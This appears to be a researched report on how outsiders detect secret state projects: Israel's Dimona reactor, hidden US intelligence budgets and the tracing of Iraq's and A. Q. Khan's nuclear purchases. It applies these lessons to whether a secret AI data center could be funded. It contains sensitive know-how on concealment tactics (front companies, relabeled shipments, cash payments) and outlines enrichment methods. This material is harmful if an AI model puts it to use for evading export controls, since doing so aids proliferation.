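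The photographs were not enough to determine what kind of reactor Israel was building. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960), an intelligence report from December 9, describes two construction areas about 1,500 feet apart. One contained the beginnings of a dome for a reactor, and the other a tall, unfinished cylinder. If the cylinder was an exhaust stack, it probably belonged to a reactor built to make plutonium. If it was a water tank, the main reactor was probably the one under the dome, and it might generate electricity as well. The analysts listed four possible reactors, which would produce between 4 and 90 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with about 6 kilograms in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

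The analysts suspected a weapons program partly because the power lines looked too large for a small research reactor and partly because of the secrecy. The cover stories had helped delay the discovery, but once the Americans knew about the reactor, they took the earlier evasions as evidence that it was for weapons.

Israel built the separation plant six stories underground. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, an online reference work, the French company Saint-Gobain supplied the plant under a separate contract and kept working on it until around 1965, although the French government had ended its official involvement in 1960. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* calls the plant a secret within a secret, known to very few people on either side of the French-Israeli agreement.

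The committee's report of December 2, 1960 correctly stated that Dimona would have a reprocessing plant and was for weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known American intelligence report to say so plainly. Later reports treated the question as open until the late 1960s. It is unclear why analysts dropped the correct conclusion. The report did not explain how the committee had reached it, and perhaps only a few people were allowed to see the evidence. In 1964, American analysts wrongly expected India to get the bomb before Israel (National Security Archive, *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*). India did not test a device until 1974.

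### Inspectors above the plant

The United States then sent scientists to Dimona to learn more, and they visited eight times between 1961 and 1969. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Scientists Find No Evidence of Nuclear Weapons at Dimona Reactor* (1962) records that after the first visit, in May 1961, the United States told other governments that the reactor appeared to be what Israel had said it was. President Kennedy still worried about the reactor and in 1963 forced Israel to accept regular visits.

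Al Majalla reports that Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They concealed the underground plant and disguised other parts of the site to fit the story that Dimona was training Israelis for a future nuclear power industry. The visitors knew that the crucial question was whether Israel was separating plutonium, so they checked for indirect evidence such as radioactive waste and how often the operators changed the fuel. In 1965 they asked what would happen to the used fuel. The site's director, Emanuel Pratt, said that it would probably go back to France. Israel never returned any, and eventually reprocessed the reactor's fuel every six months.

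The American team that inspected Dimona in 1966 saw a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit, and it recommended searching all of Israel for a hidden separation plant. The plant was underneath Dimona and was producing plutonium by that year.

In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the US embassy that Israel had finished a reprocessing plant at Dimona or was about to, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence office could neither confirm nor refute this, but found some of the claims plausible and urged that the next inspection look into them. The inspectors came in April and reported that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. It is not known whether they had been told about the tip. About a month later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled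 its first two or three nuclear devices with plutonium from Dimona.

So although the inspectors had been inside the complex, it was the informants who were right. The inspections may even have made things worse, because each reassuring report made the next warning harder to believe.

In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that the United States would accept Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel did not declare it. American visits to Dimona ended that year. From then on the American government had a reason to keep quiet, and what the public knew fell behind what officials believed. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a report that CIA analysts secretly told a congressional committee in 1981 that Israel had 10 to 20 nuclear weapons.

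The public got its first detailed look inside Dimona in October 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, gave a London newspaper about 60 photographs and an account of the underground plant. Outside experts had already concluded that Israel had the bomb, but Vanunu described a much larger and more advanced program than they had guessed. Israeli agents lured him to Italy and took him by ship to Israel, where a court sentenced him in secret to 18 years in prison. His disclosures came almost 26 years after the reactor became public and about 21 years after the separation plant was finished.

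### Seeing a site and knowing its use

Israel hid the reactor's existence for about three years after construction began, and the details of the weapons work for more than two decades after that. Iraq later kept some of its enrichment sites from being noticed at all. Israel did not need to go that far, because outsiders could know where Dimona was, photograph it and walk around inside, and still get its purpose wrong.

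Photographs showed the location and rough size of the project. The best evidence of its purpose came from people: Gomberg, the embassy's sources in 1967 and finally Vanunu. Satellite pictures of data centers also leave their purpose unclear, and an observer would probably need an insider or the operator's own records to determine it.

Better satellite cameras have not settled what Israel is building at Dimona. In September 2025 the Associated Press showed seven experts commercial satellite images of a large new structure at the site. All seven connected it to Israel's nuclear weapons program, but only three judged that it was a new heavy-water reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *Construction Detected at Israeli Nuclear Weapons Site* (2025). Gulf Today's *Satellite photos show Israel constructing nuclear weapons site* (2025) reports that the other possibility the experts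 raised was a plant for assembling weapons. More than a year later, The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) reported that American researchers had found further construction there. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

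## Secret budgets in the United States

Israel's spending gave American officials almost no warning of Dimona, but Israel had no duty to show them its accounts. The United States has hidden much larger sums from its own public, even though its constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has approved and requires it to publish accounts.

A black budget is government spending whose amount or purpose is classified. A government can hide a program's existence, its purpose, or only its total cost, and American governments have done all three.

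### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the American bomb program at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. When President Roosevelt approved the full-scale project in December 1942, the report he was given itemized only about $500 million. His advisers had warned that having to defend a request for funds before a congressional appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy.

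At first, the Manhattan Project's leaders didn't ask Congress for money. Congress had already given large sums to the Army Corps of Engineers and created a War Department fund called "Expediting Production", a title that could cover almost any wartime factory. The project drew on both. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, supervised the second fund and described the arrangement in a secret February 1945 memo to his superior, Henry Stimson (Patterson (1945), *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*).

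By 1944 this was no longer enough. Stimson went to the leaders of the House of Representatives with General George Marshall, the head of the army, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. They asked for $800 million, hidden in that year's military spending bill under "Expediting Production", and asked the leaders to discourage questions about it. A similar meeting with senators followed. One senator was invited by phone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says that only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. She found no questions about it in the records of the floor debates.

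Officials made later requests in closed sessions. Two weeks before writing his memo, Patterson asked a House subcommittee to let him move other War Department money into the fund. He told it that the project was most secret, that the President had ordered it and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

The size of the workforce drew attention to the project, even though the accounts revealed nothing. Patterson noted that the project employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting more, so members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents, along with rumors of waste and expensive housing. A Senate committee under Harry Truman wanted to inspect the site in Washington State, but Stimson talked Truman out of it. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who toured military sites at his own expense looking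 for waste, became suspicious because the army would not let him into the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel that he did not know the nature of the project either, and suggested to Stimson that they show Engel the rough cost of the land, housing and roads. Those figures were safe to share because they would have looked much the same for any large factory.

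The secret also reached at least one journalist. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, saw one of the few informed congressmen talking to a reporter and guessed from the man's guilty face what he had said. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't. The reporter's silence probably depended on the war. The budget line would have hidden the spending in peacetime too, because its title was believable and the amount was printed openly.

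### What the law permits now

The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 turned a wartime improvisation into a permanent system. It lets the CIA receive money from any other government agency, with the approval of the White House budget office, regardless of what Congress appropriated the money for. The law accepts a certificate signed by the CIA's director as a sufficient receipt for confidential spending. The agency also does not have to publish the number, names or salaries of its employees. A taxpayer, William Richardson, argued that this secrecy violated the constitutional duty to publish accounts. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether he was right.

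Today a classified sum usually passes through four stages:

1. An agency explains its request to Congress in a classified book.
2. The intelligence committees of the House and Senate write a public bill that authorizes the spending. The amounts are in a separate document, the classified schedule of authorizations.
3. The appropriations committees provide the money, mostly inside the accounts of the Defense Department, and classified annexes set out what it is for.
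4. The White House budget office releases the money, and the military departments pass it on. One such instruction, OMB's *FY2026 Department of War Apportionment* (2025), is public. It tells the departments to hand over the intelligence agencies' shares but does not make the agencies' programs public.

Some budget documents disclose the amount of secret spending but not its purpose. The Department of Defense's *Procurement, Defense-Wide*, a budget document for fiscal 2005, lists $544 million for "classified equipment" for four intelligence organizations and refers Congress to secret documents for the reasons.

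Other sums are in places where a reader would not look for them. The Air Force's budget includes "pass-through" money that goes to other agencies. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*, this will exceed $52.3 billion in 2027, or 13.4 percent of the department's plan. Money can also flow the other way. Secrecy News (2005) reported on an Air Force intelligence agency with a budget of nearly $1.3 billion, two thirds of which came from appropriations outside the Air Force. An analyst who added up the Air Force's own budget lines would have overstated the Air Force's spending and understated this agency's budget.

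More people in Congress are informed than in 1944. The intelligence committees see the classified schedule, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51* notes that any senator may review the classified material under the committee's rules. But for the most sensitive military programs, the secretary of defense can waive the normal written report and inform only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defense committee.

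### The office that did not exist

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and operates American spy satellites. The government founded it in 1961 but did not officially admit it existed until September 1992. For those 31 years, its budget was hidden in other organizations' accounts, largely the Air Force's. Its name stayed secret for about a decade. The *New York Times* mentioned the office in 1971, and a Senate committee mistakenly printed the name in a 1973 report.

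In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee announced that the NRO was building a headquarters near Dulles airport, outside Washington, for more than $300 million, and said they had not known the full cost. The complex had about a million square feet of floor space and stood in plain view, but neighbors took it for an office park belonging to Rockwell International, a defense contractor. A review by the CIA and the Pentagon found no intent to deceive Congress but criticized how the NRO had presented the costs. A year later, newspapers reported that the NRO had also accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money, and its director lost his job in 1996.

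The senators had security clearances and the legal right to ask, yet they missed a building that anyone could drive past. Secrecy hides programs from auditors as well as foreign spies. *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (Harrison, 2009) links this weaker oversight to failures such as an NRO satellite program that the government canceled in 2005 after reportedly losing $4 billion. It also lists successes, including the F-117 stealth fighter, which the Air Force developed and built in secret.

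### From a secret total to a published one

For most of the Cold War and after, the government argued that disclosing even the total for all intelligence spending would help its enemies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* recounts that the government released the totals for 1997 and 1998 and then stopped, and that lawsuits seeking further figures failed. In February 2004, according to Secrecy News' *Pentagon Publishes Intelligence Budget Data* (2004), the Pentagon published proposed spending on classified intelligence research and equipment, even though the director of central intelligence still maintained that the total was too dangerous to release.

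The 9/11 Commission recommended disclosing total spending on national intelligence, and a 2007 law required it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) keeps a table, *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, that now covers two programs: the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and the other national agencies, and the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations.

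What remained secret was the breakdown. In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of the budget summary for fiscal 2013, which Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had leaked. The total request for the national program, $52.6 billion, was a figure the government disclosed anyway. The new information was how the agencies divided it:

| Recipient | Requested for fiscal 2013, in billions |
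|---|---|
| CIA | $14.7 |
| National Security Agency (intercepted communications) | $10.8 |
| National Reconnaissance Office | $10.3 |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (maps and imagery) | $4.9 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency's general program | $4.4 |
| All others | $7.5 |

Outsiders had assumed that the National Security Agency was the most expensive of these agencies. They knew the total budget but had still underestimated the CIA's budget by a wide margin, which suggests that people can learn little about individual agencies from a total.

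The most recent totals are much higher. The requests for fiscal 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Those for 2027 come from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. (The Department of War is the Defense Department, which has used this second name since September 2025.)

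| Fiscal year | National program, in billions | Military program, in billions | Total, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, appropriated | $73.3 | $27.8 | $101.1 |
| 2026, requested | $81.9 | $33.6 | $115.5 |
| 2027, requested | $81.9 | $50.0 | $131.9 |

Congress appropriated $30.9 billion to the military program for 2026, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reported on October 30. In ODNI's table, 2025 is the last year with appropriations for both programs.

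### Finding classified money by subtraction

Outside analysts can often estimate classified spending because the lines in a budget must sum to its total. Harrison, then at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a research institute in Washington, used the Pentagon's published lists of what it buys and what research it funds. For the years before 2008, he added up every line that showed an amount and subtracted the sum from the account's printed total, which left the money with no published line. He then added the amounts for lines that had only a code name, such as "Link Plumeria", or an uninformative title, such as "Special Update Program".

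Suppose that an aircraft account has a printed total of $10 billion and these lines:

| Line | Amount, in billions |
|---|---|
| Fighters | $4.0 |
| Transport planes | $2.2 |
| Spare parts | $0.9 |
| "Special Program" | $0.3 |
| Sum of the lines | $7.4 |

The lines add up to $2.6 billion less than the printed total. Adding the $0.3 billion for the unexplained program gives an estimate of $2.9 billion in classified spending, or 29 percent of the account.

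From fiscal 2008 on, Harrison could take the classified sums directly from the budget documents. For 2010 he found $35.8 billion, about 17 percent of the Pentagon's request for equipment and research. More than 80 percent of this was in the Air Force's budget, and the Army's share rounded to zero.

The method covers equipment and research but not salaries or daily operations, and it detects money only when the budget line is missing or looks odd. It would have missed the Manhattan Project, because the project's budget line, "Expediting Production", had a printed amount and a title that sounded like ordinary war work.

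Estimates of the whole intelligence budget have used rougher clues. In Arms Control Wonk's *Mapping the Intelligence Budget* (2004), the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis started from the official 1998 total of $26.7 billion. By 2004, that would have grown to about $32 billion if it had only kept up with inflation, or about $41 billion, his estimate, if it had grown as fast as the defense budget. He also discussed an official chart that compared the agencies' budgets without giving numbers. The Defense Mapping Agency had published its budget of $826 million elsewhere, so the length of its bar gave the scale for the others.

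The next year a senior intelligence official, Mary Margaret Graham, mentioned at a conference that the budget was $44 billion. Lewis (2005), in *$44 B Intelligence Budget*, pointed out that he had come close. It is unclear exactly what Graham's figure included, since ODNI's table gives $40.9 billion for the national program alone in 2006. Another estimate, of around $60 billion, came from an unclassified slide show. It included a bar chart with no dollar figures, but an official had left the underlying numbers in the file (Federation of American Scientists, *ODNI Document Suggests a Larger Intelligence Budget*). The official total for 2007 turned out to be $63.5 billion, so that estimate was also close, perhaps partly by luck.

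### Could a data center fit?

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will cost $32 billion for construction and computing equipment and take about two years to build. That cost is nearly a third of American intelligence spending in fiscal 2025. Spread evenly over the construction period, it comes to $16 billion a year, or 16 percent of the 2025 total. This annual amount would be more than half of the military intelligence program and, before adjusting for inflation, more than the CIA's entire budget request for 2013.

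The agencies could hardly absorb that without giving up something large. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* allots the same $32 billion to additional interceptors for air and missile defense. But that bill totals nearly $1.1 trillion, and $16 billion is only about 1.5 percent of it. A government willing to spread the cost across many ordinary defense budget lines would have much more room than the intelligence agencies do.

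If the money went into budget lines openly marked as classified, analysts would probably notice the increase but still not know what it was for. The largest one-year rise in Harrison's figures, which go back to 1987, was $7.9 billion, in 2003. A secret site like Abilene would add about twice that in its first year. The request for the military intelligence program rose by $16.4 billion between fiscal 2026 and 2027, almost exactly one year's cost of such a site, and the department published no breakdown. Nothing suggests that this money is for a data center, but the published figures don't rule it out.

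No official figure shows how much the United States spent on classified AI work in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) rules out any disclosure below the total, except for unclassified appropriations. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that makes AI a priority, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026), but that does not show how much is spent on it. The Pentagon did publicly announce contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each.

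A research team would be far easier to pay for in secret than a giant data center. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 contributors to Gemini. Paying that many people $1 million each per year would cost about $1.25 billion, a little over 1 percent of the 2025 intelligence total. The national program's appropriation has often changed by more than that from one year to the next. The budget is therefore a weak sign of a project with little hardware, but a fairly strong sign of one that builds its own giant data center.

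Epoch AI argues that the Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for AI because a data center is much harder to hide. This is right about the cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, but less convincing about the workforce. The Manhattan Project had 120,000 employees and still kept its purpose from most of Congress, while the Abilene data center needs a few thousand construction workers.

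### Governments that publish less

All of these estimates depend on the detailed budgets that the United States publishes. To estimate secret spending by subtraction, an analyst needs an accurate total and an itemized list of spending, and China publishes neither in comparable detail. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China's real military spending was 40 to 90 percent higher than its announced defense budget. That range is wide enough that it could hide the cost of several data centers. The Chinese bodies that set research priorities, such as the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, also disclose little about their decisions.

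A government can also keep money out of its budget entirely. Iraq financed part of its arms buildup in the 1980s with loans from the Atlanta branch of an Italian bank, and nobody could have found these loans by reading Iraq's accounts. But few governments have a trillion-dollar defense budget in which to hide $16 billion a year. In a smaller economy, the same spending could cause shortages, borrowing or unexplained cuts elsewhere, which outsiders might notice even if the government published no budget.

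## How Iraq's and A. Q. Khan's nuclear purchases were traced

Even when a government publishes no detailed budget, its purchases abroad leave records, because foreign sellers keep invoices, drawings and shipping papers. Iraq bought much of the equipment for its secret nuclear program from foreign companies in the 1980s. Pakistan had done the same a few years earlier with the help of A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who later sold the technology to other countries. Western governments failed to recognize Iraq's main enrichment program for about nine years. They understood Khan's business much better, but watched it for more than three years before stopping it.

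Procurement-network analysis means tracing a hidden program through the companies, people, shipments and payments that supply it. Investigators used it to trace both Iraq's and A. Q. Khan's nuclear purchases, mostly after an insider had shown them where to look.

### What Iraq bought

Iraq turned to enriching uranium after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. Davis and Kay both served on the inspection teams that uncovered it.

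Iraq's program relied mainly on electromagnetic separation. A strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter isotope, which is the one used in bombs, follows a slightly tighter curve, so the two isotopes land in different places. The United States had used this process in the Manhattan Project, but by the 1980s few experts expected anyone to try it again. Much of the design was public, and the main equipment was not on nuclear export-control lists.

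Iraq began buying in 1982, according to exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement*, a case study by an American research institute. (EMIS stands for electromagnetic isotope separation.) Each seller saw only part of the project, though several had a chance to notice something odd:

| Purchase | Seller | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for magnets | Six European companies | One foundry received orders for identical pieces from two different customers |
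| About 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductor | A Finnish company | The product was so specialized that the Iraqis worried about ordering it |
| About 40 high-voltage power supplies | Seven companies in Europe and the United States | Five of the six units from one American firm had the voltage stability that separators need |
| The buildings at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for over $100 million | A Yugoslav state company | The Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult somebody else |

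The foundry had an order for six large iron pieces from an Iraqi state electrical company. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 pieces from it, six of them to the same specifications. Anyone who compared the two orders could have guessed they were for the same project. But Iraq ordered the pieces roughly shaped and finished them in Iraq, so even a suspicious manager would have had trouble telling what they were for.

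The Yugoslav builders of Tarmiya came closer to the truth. Iraq had told them that the site would make heavy military equipment. They noticed that their Iraqi supervisor needed advice on technical decisions and concluded that a hidden company was supplying the technology. They guessed that it was a Western European firm, but the hidden party was the Iraqi nuclear program. The builders rarely asked what a building was for, and they could not go back in after handing it over.

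### A British company with an Iraqi chairman

Iraq also bought a supplier. In October 1987, TMG Engineering acquired a struggling machine-tool maker in Coventry, England, which was soon renamed Matrix Churchill. TDG, an Iraqi-owned company in London, owned 89 percent of TMG, but Matrix Churchill presented its new owners as European and Middle Eastern investors, according to exportcontrols.info's *Matrix Churchill Group*. Safa al Habobi, who ran Iraq's procurement, chaired all three companies.

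Matrix Churchill made more than 600 centrifuge parts for Iraq in 1989 and early 1990. By the end of 1992, inspectors in Iraq had found 150 of the company's machine tools and linked 50 of them to the missile program.

The British government already knew a lot about this. Two senior managers at the front company, Matrix Churchill, were giving information to British intelligence: Mark Gutteridge and Paul Henderson. The government still licensed most of the exports, partly to protect these sources and partly because it feared that other European countries would take the business. Prosecutors later charged Matrix Churchill officials with deceiving the export authorities, but the case collapsed in November 1992 when the defense showed that the government had known what the machines were for.

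### The loans from Atlanta

Iraq was deep in debt from its war with Iran, and by 1987 few banks would lend to it. The exception was the Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), an Italian state-owned bank. The branch had been financing Iraqi purchases of American farm goods since 1985. Between February 1988 and April 1989, the branch signed four agreements to lend $2.16 billion for industrial goods, according to exportcontrols.info's *BNL*. The bank's head office had approved only $100 million in farm loans and $50 million in secured credit.

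The branch paid out about $800 million through letters of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay an exporter who presents certain documents, such as proof of shipment, so each payment left a description of the goods. The branch moved another $800 million directly into Iraqi accounts in the United States and falsified its records to hide this. For some of these transfers, the only paperwork was a fax from TDG in London listing companies and the amounts they were owed.

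Sources disagree about how much was lent to Iraq. The American indictment alleged more than $4 billion in unauthorized loans, including over $2 billion in industrial loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Loans to Iraq May Have Funded Arms, U.S. Alleges* (1991). A congressional committee counted $2.9 billion approved and about $1.8 billion paid out (Los Angeles Times' *Fed Penalizes Italian Bank* (1991)). The figures probably differ partly because the farm loans were counted differently.

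The word "unauthorized" is also debatable. According to American Banker's *Trial Set for Lavoro Manager*, the judge in the branch manager's case concluded that bank officials "knew or closed their eyes".

The scheme ended because BNL employees informed American officials, who raided the branch in August 1989, 18 months after the first industrial agreement. Five months later the bank and Iraq settled their dispute, and Iraq was allowed to use the $600 million it had not yet drawn. The loans had paid for thousands of purchases, many of them civilian. The scandal made Iraq's arms buying much more visible, but nobody outside Iraq recognized the electromagnetic program for almost two more years.

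### What finally revealed the enrichment program

During the Gulf War in early 1991, American analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. A plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced the Americans that the site mattered. They bombed it heavily, still without knowing what it was.

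The ceasefire required Iraq to admit UN inspectors. While the first team was there in May 1991, an Iraqi defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. His account explained what the inspectors had seen at Tarmiya, where the largest building had an extraordinarily large electricity supply but no sign of centrifuges. Overhead photographs showed Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects that might be parts of magnets.

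On June 28 the inspectors arrived without warning at a military compound in Fallujah. The guards kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. Under pressure from the UN, Iraq then declared its enrichment programs.

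Inspectors found the purchasing records last. In September a team discovered them, along with personnel files, in downtown Baghdad, across the street from the hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. The Iraqis held the team in a parking lot for four days before agreeing to let both sides copy the papers. Investigators eventually had about 70,000 pages to help them work out how Iraq had made its purchases. The trail of purchases was therefore excellent evidence, but only for people who already understood what it showed.

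Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have raised suspicion earlier. They point out that intelligence agencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and independent experts had overlooked the possibility of electromagnetic separation. Some experts doubted it even after inspectors began finding the evidence. American policy also favored Iraq in its war with Iran, which may have made officials less curious.

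### Khan's network and the BBC China

Khan worked for a Dutch company involved in uranium enrichment in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. A chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates Pakistan's first purchases to August 1975, when a physicist at its embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch company for devices that control centrifuge motors. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could keep watching him. Khan later said he had bought mainly through front companies abroad, including some in Japan and Singapore, which charged commissions of 15 to 25 percent (exportcontrols.info).

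Khan then used his suppliers to sell to others. One of his closest associates was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met him while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. In the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Tahir describes sending two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, so no bank could have flagged the payment.

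Libya asked Khan for help in 1997 and ordered a complete centrifuge plant. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* estimates that the plant's 10,000 centrifuges would have needed about a million parts. Khan's associates bought or made the parts in several countries, with suppliers or middlemen from Switzerland, Turkey, Germany, Britain and South Africa.

Many of the parts came from a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, that belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE. It had about 30 permanent employees, who believed they were making components for the oil and gas industry. Tahir had placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, there as a consultant. Tinner took back his drawings after each job and deleted the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The factory sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003.

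The police said that the aluminum SCOPE used was not a controlled material, so buying it aroused no suspicion. That may not be true of all the aluminum. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, contains a June 2002 invoice that includes high-strength tubes for centrifuge rotors, which the institute says are on a nuclear-related list.

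By then the CIA had a source inside the factory. According to the reporters Sanger and Bonner, satellites followed the fourth shipment to Dubai, where someone relabeled it "used machinery" and put it on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. The ship was stopped at Taranto, Italy, on October 4, 2003, and officials removed five containers bound for Libya.

Malaysian nuclear officials who saw photographs of the seized parts could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge. They said the parts could fit many industrial or even household machines, and that nobody could judge their purpose without knowing about the secret network. The containers held 2,208 identical casings and 10,549 of another small part. These quantities would look suspicious to someone who already suspected a centrifuge plant, but a legitimate supplier of pump parts might also ship that many.

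### Three and a half years of watching

British intelligence picked up occasional clues during the 1990s that Khan was discussing sales. By April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, was linking him to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. In March 2002 it knew that he had production facilities in Malaysia. By January 2003, nine months before the seizure, it was worried about Libya's progress. The CIA had been watching Khan since the late 1990s. "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities ..." a former CIA official says in Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*.

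Britain and the United States delayed deliberately because they wanted to identify the other suppliers and customers, and an early arrest would have warned them. But Libya received uranium gas in about 2001, and three shipments had left the Malaysian factory before the one on the BBC China. Tahir claimed that other goods for Libya on the same ship got through, and that he sent electrical equipment there two weeks later without trouble. The Malaysian police found this surprising. The seizure did lead investigators to a workshop in South Africa, where they found a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges (Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*).

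Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programs, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The public thus learned the details almost four years after British intelligence began to piece them together.

A presidential commission compared American estimates with what inspectors found in Libya. Its *Case Study* calls the intelligence work largely a success, since the agencies knew fairly accurately what nuclear equipment Libya had. They were much worse at judging what Libya could do with it. In 2001 they had moved their earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to 2007, a date that turned out to be unrealistic. The commission blamed this partly on the volume of reports about purchases, which had led analysts to treat buying parts as almost the same as building a weapon.

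### How procurement-network analysis works

The method has five steps:

1. Start from a buyer, or an agent of that buyer, that is already known to be involved.
2. Search company registries for firms that share its directors, addresses or phone numbers.
3. Match these firms with trade records and, where possible, payments.
4. Rank the connections by how unlikely they are to be a coincidence.
5. Look for independent confirmation, such as an inspection, an insider or the supplier's own files.

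The second step can begin with a free database such as OpenCorporates. It lists directors, registered addresses and incorporation dates for more than 150 million companies, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. C4ADS (2019), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, stresses that most of the value comes from combining such records. For example, combining registry and customs records can link a company's imports to the other companies its director works for.

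In an invented example, customs officers have caught Orchid Trading delivering vacuum pumps to a weapons laboratory. A registry search finds three companies that share at least one detail with Orchid. An analyst scores each shared detail as one divided by the number of other companies that have it.

| Company | What it shares with Orchid | Other companies with that detail | Score | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
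| Birch Tools | Director; phone number | 2; 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 40 vacuum pumps |
| Dogwood Supply | Director | 2 | 0.5 | 45 vacuum pumps |
| Cedar Freight | Address | 1,800 | 0.0006 | Garden furniture |

Cedar's score is very low because its address belongs to a professional company-registration agent. Birch has the strongest link because nobody else uses that phone number. Trade records show that Orchid imported 35 pumps of the same model, so the three related firms bought a total of 120, although no supplier sold more than 45. If bank records also show that Orchid paid Dogwood's supplier, Dogwood moves up the list.

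None of this proves that Birch and Dogwood work for the laboratory. Their director may run an ordinary business that sells pumps to food-packing plants and made one illegal delivery through Orchid. To tell which is true, the analyst has to find out where the other pumps went.

Starting from a known buyer matters because a broad search produces too many false alarms. C4ADS's *Risky Business* (2017) applied the method to North Korea. It found 5,233 Chinese companies that had traded with the country from 2013 to 2016, and a small number of connected firms accounted for much of the trade (North Korean Economy Watch's *New report on North Korea’s proliferation financing system* (2017)). Suppose that 50 of the 5,233 were fronts, and that a test caught 90 percent of the fronts but also flagged 5 percent of the honest firms. It would flag 45 fronts and about 259 honest firms, so only about 15 percent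 of the flagged companies would be fronts. If the same 50 fronts were among millions of companies, the share would be far lower.

Researchers can also start from published investigations. In *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks*, Mallory, Geneson and colleagues (2025) mapped North Korea's sanctions evasion from 12 years of reports by a UN panel and used the map to rank targets for enforcement, though it leaves out whatever the panel missed.

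In Iraq's case, the method could probably have exposed Matrix Churchill, because Habobi chaired both the firm and its owners. The electromagnetic program would have been harder to expose. An analyst with every supplier's records might have connected the purchases of iron, copper and power supplies, but would still have needed to think of a process that most experts had dismissed.

### What banks look for

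Proliferation financing means providing money or financial services for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for the missiles that carry them. The international rules for banks come from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that also sets standards against money laundering. Its proliferation rules are narrower than this definition and require countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has listed in connection with weapons programs. Since 2020, they have also required governments and banks to assess the risk that somebody will breach or evade those sanctions.

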